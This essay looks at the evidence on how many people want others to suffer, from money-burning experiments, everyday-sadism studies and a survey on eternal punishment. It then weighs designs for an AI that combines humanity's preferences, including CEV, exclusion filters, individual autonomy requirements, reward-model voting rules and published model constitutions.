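In Yudkowsky's example, a hostile group of about 1% is enough to ruin a negotiation over the world's future. How worrying this is depends on how many people want others to suffer for its own sake, and how many would still want it if they knew more and had thought it over. Psychologists and economists have some evidence on how many people want this now, though the results of most of their studies also reflect envy, fear or a sense of fairness.

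### Paying to destroy other people's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four. The players won money by betting, and two in each group also got extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet. All four could see how much the others had, and could then pay to "burn" each other's money anonymously, at a price of between 2p and 25p for every pound destroyed. Nobody could make money this way, but 62.5% of the players did it, and the average player lost almost half their earnings. A higher price did not reduce the number of people who burned others' money.

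The choice of victims suggests that players had motives other than spite. Those without the bonus burned bonus money much more readily than money won by betting, so they seem to have been objecting to an unfair advantage. Players with the bonus often expected an attack. One wrote that the others were bound to strike and added, "So I fried them first (1000 each!), heh, heh, heh". The laughter suggests that self-defence wasn't the only motive.

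Later experiments removed the fear of attack. *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning* (Celse, 2021) describes a follow-up by Zizzo in which only a few randomly chosen players could burn other players' money. Nobody had a reason to strike first, but about half still burned money. In Celse's own experiment, only one player in each pair could burn money, and about 35% of the 184 such players who had less than their partner did so. The results cover only those 184.

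Celse also tested whether fairness was the reason. In one version, a computer assigned the sums at random, and in the other, players earned them in a timed mouse-clicking task. People who cared about fairness should have left the earned money alone, but 39% burned when the money was earned and 32% when it was random, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who burned also destroyed almost twice as much when the money was earned. These results look more like envy than fairness. But players could at most bring their partners down to their own level, so the experiment can't show whether anyone wanted a partner to end up worse off than himself.

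In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) also tried to remove envy as a motive. In their "joy-of-destruction" game, two players each receive some money and decide how much of the other's money to destroy. When the computer also destroyed money at random, which let players hide what they had done, players destroyed money in almost 40% of their decisions. They rarely did so when everyone could see who was responsible.

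They attribute this to a visceral pleasure in being nasty. That may be right, but the pairs played repeatedly, so someone who kept losing money might have suspected the other player and retaliated. Players may also have been bored, because they could do little in the game except destroy money. Celse similarly asks whether the usual results of money-burning games are artefacts of how the experiments work. The 40% is a share of decisions, so we can't tell from it how many people were nasty.

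Playing only once removes the motive of revenge for earlier rounds. *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects* reports a one-shot version with 172 players, in which anyone who destroyed their partner's money also lost some of their own. Only about 10% did so. This is probably the best of these figures for measuring plain nastiness, although some of the 10% may have expected their partner to attack, and others may have held back out of shame. Destroying a little of a stranger's money is also much milder than wanting him tortured.

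### Everyday sadism

The psychologist Erin Buckels and colleagues (2013) tested for cruelty more directly by asking 71 people to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs in a grinder, helping someone else kill them, cleaning toilets, or enduring painfully cold ice water. A hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. About 27% chose to kill the bugs, and they scored highest on a questionnaire about sadistic impulses. But someone might choose that job just to avoid cleaning toilets, so 27% is not an estimate of how many people are sadists.

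The second experiment is more convincing. Participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise, but some had to complete a tedious task first. When no task was required, people who scored high on sadism were aggressive, as were people with other unpleasant traits, such as psychopathy. Only those who scored high on sadism were willing to do the task for the chance to hurt their opponent.

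Boredom is unlikely to explain the participants' behavior, since what they did was itself boring, and their opponent had not provoked them. So some ordinary people seem to want to hurt others for its own sake. But the experiment doesn't show how many, and it gives little evidence about whether they would want to do anything worse than make an unpleasant noise.

### Wanting people to suffer forever

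*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports an online survey in six countries about a much worse harm, extreme punishment. Of the 3,082 adults who took part, 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement and also said both that the most immoral people should feel unbearable pain "forever" and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
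|---|---|---|
| If hell doesn't exist, we should create it for all evil people | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people suffer forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

In an earlier pilot, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that we should create hell for sinners if it didn't exist.

These numbers are alarming, but online surveys are unreliable, especially about something so abstract. Many participants contradicted themselves from one question to the next, the samples weren't representative, and the translations may have changed the meaning. Someone who ticks "forever" might be horrified to see even an hour of the punishment. But a person clicking at random would rarely give all three answers, and the shares stayed about the same when the analysis included people who had failed the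 attention checks.

The survey seems to measure mostly a desire for retribution. Agreement that we should create hell correlated at only 0.25 with scores on a sadism scale, so many people who agreed were probably not sadists. Some may think justice requires the suffering but take no pleasure in it, and others may only hope that hell would deter people from doing evil. The questions don't separate these motives.

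Even if only one in ten of those who wanted to create hell meant it, they would still be more than 1% of the participants in every country. But the group in Yudkowsky's example would torment everyone else, whereas most of these people probably want hell only for a minority. More than half of all participants said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%. Seven per cent of eight billion people is 560 million, far more than the number of history's worst tyrants and their helpers.

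### How hostile people think others are

People also tend to overestimate how many others want to hurt them. In the one-shot game, *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects* found that players expected about 23% of their partners to destroy money, more than twice the real rate. Players who expected an attack were more likely to attack.

The error can be much larger in politics. Joseph Mernyk and colleagues (2022) asked American Democrats and Republicans how much the other party's supporters approved of political violence. Participants' estimates were 245% to 442% too high, so if the true level were 10 on a scale of 100, they would have guessed between about 35 and 54. Telling people the true level reduced their own support for violence by 34%. In another experiment, it reduced their willingness to take part in violence by 44%, and their support for violence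 was still lower about a month later.

If Boris supports violence only because he thinks Ana's side is about to attack, he is frightened, and he would presumably be happy if neither side attacked. The correction is also a small test of the effect of better information. About a third of the support for violence disappeared once people knew one relevant fact. The rest might depend on other false beliefs that a longer conversation would correct, or it might be real hostility.

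### What cruel people would want after reflection

Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that even most people we think of as evil would, on reflection, want a world full of happy and fulfilled beings. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's concept, which Habryka applies to one person at a time. The claim is fairly modest, because Habryka compares such a world with an empty universe or one shaped by an AI with inhuman values. A future could be better than both and still much worse than the one most people would choose.

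The main argument is that most cruelty comes from circumstances. A dictator has to bribe his cronies and crush his rivals to stay in power, whether or not he wants to, and he could stop if his position were secure. Habryka adds that reaching the top depends more on competence than on wickedness, and that every country exaggerates how evil its enemies' leaders are.

Money-burning experiments give some evidence that circumstances matter. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, people destroy more of each other's money in Namibia than in Ukraine, and more in the dry parts of Namibia than in the wetter ones. Prediger and colleagues used differences in rainfall to show that scarcity itself increases destruction. That is good evidence about the effect of poverty, but it doesn't show that people who had everything they needed would stop destroying each other's money altogether.

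The history of dictators is less encouraging. In a comment on Habryka's post, Kaj Sotala points out that Stalin and North Korea's Kim dynasty became much more brutal once nobody could restrain them. This makes it harder to believe that power alone would make such people gentler, though it isn't a clean test either, since Stalin never seems to have felt safe.

Habryka's other main argument is that very few people would want to create the enormous numbers of new victims needed to make the future worse than nothing. Someone who hates Bob could torment him and thousands of other enemies forever while trillions of people elsewhere still lived good lives. A ruler might want crowds of admirers or opponents to humiliate, but Habryka expects a powerful AI to design beings so specialised for these roles that they probably couldn't suffer.

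One commenter objects that the same reasoning should apply to happiness. If the ruler's victims would turn into unfeeling props, it isn't clear why his contented subjects wouldn't too. This is a serious problem because Habryka's argument requires people to care deeply about whether others are really happy but only superficially about whether they really suffer. Habryka points out that even Putin has friends, and almost everyone does love somebody, but many people also hate somebody and usually want that person's misery to be real.

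### Whether people would endorse their cruelty

Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thinks that some people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake and wouldn't be satisfied with admiration. He also worries about the religious zealot, who might begin by wanting sinners in hell because he thinks God wants them there. Over time, their suffering could become part of his idea of a just world, and he might still want it after learning that there was no God. The survey gives this some support, since China, where most people are atheists or agnostics, was among the countries where more people wanted to create hell.

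Habryka replies that cruelty could be a normal part of human nature and people could still reliably give it up when they think about it. He puts the chance that Putin has a lasting taste for torture at about 3%.

Some people argue that a sadist only wants a feeling. If he stopped enjoying his power over others, he would probably stop using it, so he might be just as happy with an illusion that hurt nobody. Habryka isn't convinced, even though the argument supports his conclusion, because almost any preference could be redescribed as a wish for the pleasure of satisfying it. His objection seems right, and Harsanyi made much the same point about love and success.

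Sotala describes hatred as something like a compulsion. However much Bob suffers, the person who hates him is furious that he isn't suffering more. Habryka finds it hard to believe that anyone would endorse this after reflection, because it looks like a harmful habit that people would want to be rid of. Sotala agrees that some people would want to be rid of it, but says others might realise that giving up their hatred would be good for Bob, and so make sure that their reflection never led them to give it up.

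If so, the result could depend on the order in which a person changes. A critic of Habryka's post imagines Hitler gaining perfect knowledge and complete control of his own mind. If the knowledge came first, he might realise that Jews had not caused what he blamed on them, but if the control came first, he might fix his Nazi values so that nothing he learned later could change them. One reply is that a good method of extrapolation would include every order and act only on what most of the results had in common. This might protect everyone else from Hitler, but it doesn't settle which result he really wants.

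The critic guesses that between 5% and 50% of people would still value suffering for its own sake after reflection. Another participant in the discussion guesses that about 1% of people are more sadistic than empathetic, and that the risk would be about 10% for someone who had gained absolute power. These guesses differ by as much as a factor of fifty, and none rests on much data.

Zach Stein-Perlman has a more practical worry that a dictator with a powerful AI might never reflect, or might not listen when it told him he was wrong. Habryka answers that such a ruler would have centuries to think and would surely want to become more intelligent. But the ruler could become much better at getting what he wants without ever asking whether he should want it. This possibility doesn't change his extrapolated volition, but it is a strong reason not to give him power and hope that he will improve.

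### What data could settle

Better surveys could show how many people want others' suffering for its own sake. Researchers could ask people who want to create hell whether they would still want it if it deterred nobody, or if the people in it had become kind. They could discuss the answers with respondents for a few hours and ask again a month later, as Mernyk and colleagues did after their correction. Habryka's view would look much more plausible if almost everyone changed their mind. If most respondents still wanted hell after they understood what eternal pain would involve, his critics would have a better case.

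Habryka's argument assumes that nearly everyone would rather know the truth, and that many hateful wishes would disappear once they did. He suggests a survey on whether people would want to keep false beliefs. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics resist reflection and may still endorse their values after it. It estimates that hundreds of millions of people hold fanatical views, based mainly on how many support ideological violence. Habryka objects that most of these people are nothing like the incorrigible fanatic the essay describes, and would mellow if the people around them did. Researchers could test this by following people who leave extremist movements, or whose movements collapse, to see how many still want their old enemies to suffer.

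No experiment can follow someone through centuries of reflection with a superhuman adviser. Even with a perfect simulation, someone would have to decide which changes count as improvements and which would turn the person into somebody else. One commenter complains that nobody has defined the procedure precisely enough to say what it would produce for anyone. Until someone does, a confident answer about Putin is partly a guess about how the procedure would work.

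People also disagree about values, which no data could settle. One commenter would rather have no future at all than a paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physically possible, while Habryka thinks enough happy lives would outweigh that person's suffering. Even if they agreed on exactly what Putin would do with the universe, they could still disagree about whether an empty one would be better.

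## Whose values a decision procedure for everyone should serve

If Ana's town adopts a bad rule for weighing people's wishes, she can complain, vote against it next year or move away. Suppose instead that one very capable AI makes decisions for the whole world, and nobody can overrule it or leave. Its designers have to decide in advance whose wishes it will consider and how it will combine them. They can't leave this to the AI, because it would need an answer before it could consult anyone.

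Great power also removes the risks that usually restrain hostile people. In Cederborg's example, 51% of people would mildly like to hurt the other 49%. In an ordinary country, they would probably leave the minority alone, because persecution could start a civil war. If each of them would gain 1 unit of enjoyment from the persecution and lose 5 in the fighting, none of them would vote for it. But an AI that could hurt the minority without any risk would reduce that loss to 0.

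Many voting rules satisfy the *Condorcet criterion*, which says that an option must win if it would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. The majority's favourite would beat every other option by 51 to 49, so an AI that followed such a rule would have to carry out the persecution. Adding up gains and losses would protect a minority this large, but not a lone victim in the Colosseum.

### What people would want if they knew more

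In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI of this kind should start from what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer. The AI would model people's minds, work out how their wishes would change, and act where the resulting wishes agreed. In Arbital's example, it would prevent an AI from turning people into paperclips, since nearly everyone would presumably still not want that, but it would not interfere with pizza toppings, since people would probably go on disagreeing about them.

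In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. If Fred hated Steve less, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill him. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated volition. This works because Fred already disapproves of his own hatred. Someone who was proud of their hatred might keep it, and people disagree about how many would.

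Yudkowsky also hopes that hatreds will cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while people who love everyone, like Gandhi, want compatible things, so the loving wishes add up. This seems plausible for two groups of similar size, but it doesn't help a small group that everyone else hates, because the haters all want the same thing.

A firm minority can outweigh a lukewarm majority, as in the later parliamentary version, and preventing something takes less agreement than making it happen. The 49% could therefore easily block the 51%. But Yudkowsky says in the same essay that a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite these rules, because he means the procedure only as a starting point. He accepts that 80% of people might use that power to disenfranchise the other 20%.

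### Why everyone alive

Yudkowsky would include everyone mainly because the programmers happen to have the job and deserve no bigger say than anyone else. He asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers building such an AI who were afraid of getting it wrong. He would want them to include the whole world, and they would want the same from him, since neither side could persuade the other to include only its own people. He then considers Dennis, who thinks it would be fair if he owned the world. If nobody may mention their own name when proposing a rule, Dennis can't ask for this, and nobody else has a reason to.

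Arbital adds that people can agree on a rule that includes everyone alive before they know what the rule will produce. Alice may expect to disagree with Bob, but she can't easily persuade Carol that the AI should follow only Alice's wishes. The entry also treats fairness as not being a jerk. It includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI because they will have to live in the resulting world, and ignoring living people just because they are powerless would be jerkish.

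A commenter on the entry doubts that this boundary is so obvious. A rich person might prefer to weight people by their present influence, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. If the aim is to avoid a fight, it would be more natural to give each powerful person enough influence that he has no reason to oppose the project. Equal weights would instead take away most of the influence that researchers, investors and regulators have now. This objection seems right. Equal inclusion makes sense if people deserve an equal say, but it is a poor way to placate those who could stop the project. Placating them would also reward whoever could cause the most trouble, which is how hostile people gained power in bargaining.

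The boundary also leaves out animals and any future digital minds that can suffer. Arbital replies that if animals deserve protection, people's extrapolated volitions will protect them, and that nobody knows what strange things an extrapolated animal might want. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, compares this with an AI that extrapolates the volitions of only men, or of only the chief executive of the company that built it. These people might also come to care about everyone else after enough reflection, but few people would accept the risk. Moret thinks the risk is greater for animals, given how humans treat them on factory farms.

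Arbital concedes that its first two replies would equally justify consulting only the people who built the AI, so it relies on a third, that animals don't fund the project and can't get angry about being left out. But that is a point about power, and it would exclude infants too. The entry includes infants partly because their relatives might take offence, though plenty of people would take offence on behalf of animals. A better response to the worry about strange wishes would be to include pigs by counting their interest in not suffering, without asking what a superintelligent pig would want.

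### A safeguard against a selfish majority

Suppose 90% of people would, even after reflection, want a world in which they had rights themselves but could own artificial people and hurt them. The victims don't exist yet, so they have no vote, and the majority would enjoy its power so much that the other 10% couldn't outweigh it. For this case, Arbital describes a procedure with three stages:

1. The AI works out what everyone would want.
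2. It works out what the contributors to the project would want, weighted by how much they contributed, and lets their extrapolated volition vote yes or no on the first result. If the vote is yes, the AI carries out that result.
3. If the vote is no, the AI starts again with everyone, but drops the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would act without any concern for others if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on the new result, and if they reject it too, the AI shuts down.

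The contributors can't amend anything. The AI also removes any hope of getting a better deal by voting no, so they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. This follows a distinction Yudkowsky drew in 2004, when he wrote that "steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". He suggested that a single "Last Judge" might look at the outcome and approve or stop it.

In a population of a hundred, the third stage could make everyone's future depend on the wishes of ten people. That may be better than slavery, but the safeguard works only if the contributors are less selfish than the majority. If they were equally selfish, they would vote yes at the second stage and the third would never begin.

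### Whether the people it drops could complain

Arbital argues that nobody the AI drops has coherent grounds to complain, and calls this "poetic justice". Suppose Alice would have ignored everyone else if she had had the power. If acting unilaterally is acceptable, the contributors may drop her. If it isn't, she was wrong to be willing to do it herself.

The argument doesn't show that the contributors treat Alice fairly, though it might embarrass her. If someone steals a thief's bicycle, the thief may find it awkward to complain, but the theft is still wrong and somebody else could say so. Similarly, Dora, who would never have ignored anyone, could complain on Alice's behalf.

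Alice also hasn't done anything. The AI excludes her because of what an idealised version of her would do with power she will never have. On the usual theories of self-defence, that is far too little to make her liable to harm. But losing a say in how to run the world is different from losing a right not to be harmed. A town may refuse to make someone mayor because of what he would do in office, even if he has committed no crime. This argument defends the third stage better than poetic justice does, because it depends on protecting other people rather than on Alice's hypocrisy.

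Protecting others also justifies only denying Alice power over them, not ignoring her if she falls ill. Once the AI excludes her, her health matters only as far as the remaining people care about it. They would probably look after her, since the AI keeps the people who care about others, but she would depend on their kindness.

The filter would also miss many hostile people, because it screens only for indifference to others. If Boris had unchecked power, he might consult the whole world and care about everyone except Ana. The 51% might willingly hold a vote before hurting the 49%. A zealot might torture heretics because he cares about their souls.

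### Dave's knuckles

Cederborg doesn't think a final check is enough, because the check might also fail. On this view, the basic mistake is to build an AI that does what a group wants. In Cederborg's example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it, but everyone else would prefer that he didn't. Dave and the others agree about everything else, they all feel equally strongly, and none of them has views about personal autonomy. The AI could change Dave without any side effects.

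An AI that does what this group wants will change him, but an AI that gives each person meaningful influence over which preferences it adopts *about that person* will leave him alone. So an AI that always does what the group wants cannot give everyone this influence.

The conflict resembles Sen's paradox but is easier to resolve. Because Dave disagrees with the others, his liberty conflicts only with a majority's preference, not a unanimous one, and most people would side with him.

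Real people have views about autonomy, and a well-informed humanity would probably tell the AI to leave Dave alone when the issue is only knuckles. But Dave would then be safe only because other people happened to want him to be, and people often care less about the autonomy of those they hate.

Cederborg thinks that people overlook this danger because they imagine that humanity has a will of its own, which would object if an AI hurt its members. But no such will exists until somebody chooses a rule for combining people's wishes, and different rules produce different wills. Cederborg compares the group to a man called Gregg who wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave none of his cells alive. An AI that obeyed him would kill every cell without making any mistake. Serving a group perfectly could likewise be terrible for someone in it. The comparison is a little unfair to groups, since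 people can look after one another's interests, whereas Gregg has no reason to look after his cells'.

### What the requirement would forbid

Cederborg concludes that an AI is unsafe unless each person has meaningful influence over the preferences it adopts about them. The argument is that a clever AI that wanted to hurt someone would find a way around almost any restriction, so it is safer to control what the AI wants. Cederborg considers this influence necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

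How workable the requirement is depends on what "meaningful" and "about" mean, and Cederborg admits that some cases are unclear. One vote among eight billion is obviously not meaningful influence. Suppose meaningful influence means a veto, and Boris is walking towards Ana's house with a burning torch. It would be absurd if the AI needed his permission to stop him. Presumably it doesn't, because it can adopt the aim of keeping Ana safe, which is about her, and stop Boris as a means to that. In Dave's case, by contrast, Cederborg specifies that changing him is not a means to anything else. But an AI that cared only about Ana's safety might lock Boris up for life, and the requirement wouldn't prevent that.

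The rule would prevent punishment for its own sake. If Boris had burned the house down, Ana might think he deserved prison even if sending him there deterred nobody. The AI could adopt that aim only if Boris agreed. Many people would find this outrageous, but the same rule protects a heretic from a fanatic who is just as sure that the heretic deserves to suffer.

Infants can't use a veto, so somebody would have to use it for them. Yudkowsky worries that an AI extrapolating only an infant's own wishes might never let the infant become an ordinary human being, because the idea that it should grow up is in its parents' minds, not its own.

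Some disputes aren't about people. In the discussion below the essay, Cederborg imagines two men who follow different versions of ancient Egyptian religion. Builders once took apart an older temple and used its stones for a newer one, which is now also in ruins. One man thinks that anyone who can use the stones to rebuild the older temple must do so, and the other thinks the same about the newer one. Neither wish is hostile, but if everyone had a veto over everything, these two could block any action by the AI, because each would rather have no AI in charge than one that failed in this duty. Cederborg's requirement avoids this by covering only preferences about people, but the AI would need another rule to decide what to do with the stones.

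Yudkowsky considered giving people control over their own lives from the start and decided against it. A collective procedure can later choose to hand control to individuals, but if the designers begin by fixing what each person controls, nobody can change it afterwards, so any mistakes become permanent. He rejects a built-in bill of rights for a similar reason. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and he expects humanity's extrapolated volition to write a better list.

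That is a good argument against a long and detailed list. But a majority can also permanently harm a minority before anyone writes the list, and a right not to be tortured is unlikely to be one of the three mistakes.

### Four designs and one hostile minority

Suppose that 1% of people, including Boris, would still want everyone else to suffer no matter how long they reflected. The AI has to decide whether to torture the other 99%, whether to treat an illness that only the hostile 1% have, and whether to put a noisy power station next to Ana's house or at a site where one neighbour would hear it instead, when the choice makes no difference to anyone else.

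| Design | Torturing the 99% | Treating the illness | The power station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include everyone equally | Depends on how the AI combines wishes | Counts in full | Malice can decide it |
| Exclude hostile people | They have no say | Counts only if others care | They have no say |
| Exclude hostile preferences | No weight, if the AI recognises the wish | Counts in full | No weight, if the AI recognises the wish |
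| Include everyone, with protected rights | Forbidden | Counts in full | Malice can decide it, unless a right covers it |

Under *equal inclusion*, the outcome depends entirely on how people's wishes are combined. The hostile 1% would lose a vote on torture but could win large concessions in bargaining that starts from a lottery. A hostile majority would win any vote.

*Excluding hostile people* deals with the torture and the power station, but makes hostile people's medical treatment depend on the goodwill of others. It also gives people a strong incentive to get their enemies classified as hostile. Yudkowsky dislikes even the milder idea of giving wise and kind people extra weight, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement".

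*Excluding hostile preferences* treats Boris much better, since his illness still counts, but such preferences are hard to recognise. A commenter on Cederborg's essay suggests removing any wish that others should suffer. Cederborg answers that a fanatic may not have such a wish. He may want the most powerful being in the world to be ethical, and believe that an ethical being would punish heretics. Or he may just think it would be nice if heretics underwent a particular treatment, without caring how it felt to them. A filter for cruelty could miss either kind of fanatic. It would be safer to ask whom a wish would affect and let that person refuse, although the first kind would say that his wish is about the AI rather than heretics.

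Yudkowsky also objects that designers who extrapolated people's compassion but not their hatred would be relying on their own judgement that compassion is better. He would rather let the AI work this out from everyone's wish to be a better person. This approach is modest, but it protects the victims only if most people, on reflection, want to give up their hatred.

*Protected rights*, unlike a filter on hostile preferences, don't require the AI to recognise anyone's motives. It may not torture people, whether the demand comes from sadists, sincere believers or 99% of humanity. If bargaining also has to start from everyone respecting everyone else's rights, the hostile group can't demand concessions in return for giving up torture. But no plausible list of rights would determine where to put every power station, so malice could still influence smaller decisions. Designers could therefore use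 rights against the worst harms and the filter for everything else.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the assumption that a single AI should serve everybody's combined preferences. They would prefer many AI systems, each following standards for its role that its stakeholders have negotiated and agreed on. A hostile group would then gain less by capturing any one system. But if the others need Boris's agreement, they still have to decide which of his objections count.

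### What AI developers do now

Developers already face a small version of this problem when they train chatbots on people's judgements. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. People pick the better of two answers to the same question. Developers train a *reward model* to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. When people disagree, this method amounts to a voting system.

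With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the method ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which here means how often an answer beats a randomly chosen alternative. If developers first replace people's individual choices with the majority's choice, as many do, the ranking instead follows the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many other answers each one beats by a majority.

The difference could matter to a minority. Suppose 51 of 100 people prefer a joke that humiliates the other 49 to a harmless joke, and a harmless joke to no joke. The 49 prefer the harmless joke to no joke, and no joke to the cruel one.

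| Answer | Average share of comparisons won | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Cruel joke | 51% | 2 |
| Harmless joke | 74.5% | 1 |
| No joke | 24.5% | 0 |

The Borda count favours the harmless joke, unlike the Copeland rule, which favours the cruel one. But the Borda count protects the 49 only because "no joke" is among the answers. Without that answer, the cruel joke wins 51 to 49 under both rules.

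Neither rule accounts for how much the joke hurts. A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly, and Halpern and colleagues explain that the same set of comparisons could come from populations with very different gains and losses. Under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one would provide enough information to better protect those who lose most. Some researchers instead train several reward models for groups with different values. That avoids forcing everyone into one compromise, but a hostile group might get a model that shares its hostility.

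Some developers also write down principles for their models. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026 lists factors to weigh, including how severe and reversible a harm would be and how many people it would affect. It also sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons. This is closest to the fourth design, with weighing inside fixed limits, though the limits restrict what the model itself may do and aren't a full list of people's rights. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself produced by combining people's views, and that someone still has to use discretion when its principles conflict. Anthropic gives no formula for trading severity against numbers, so a model comparing one death with a million headaches would have to use its own judgement.
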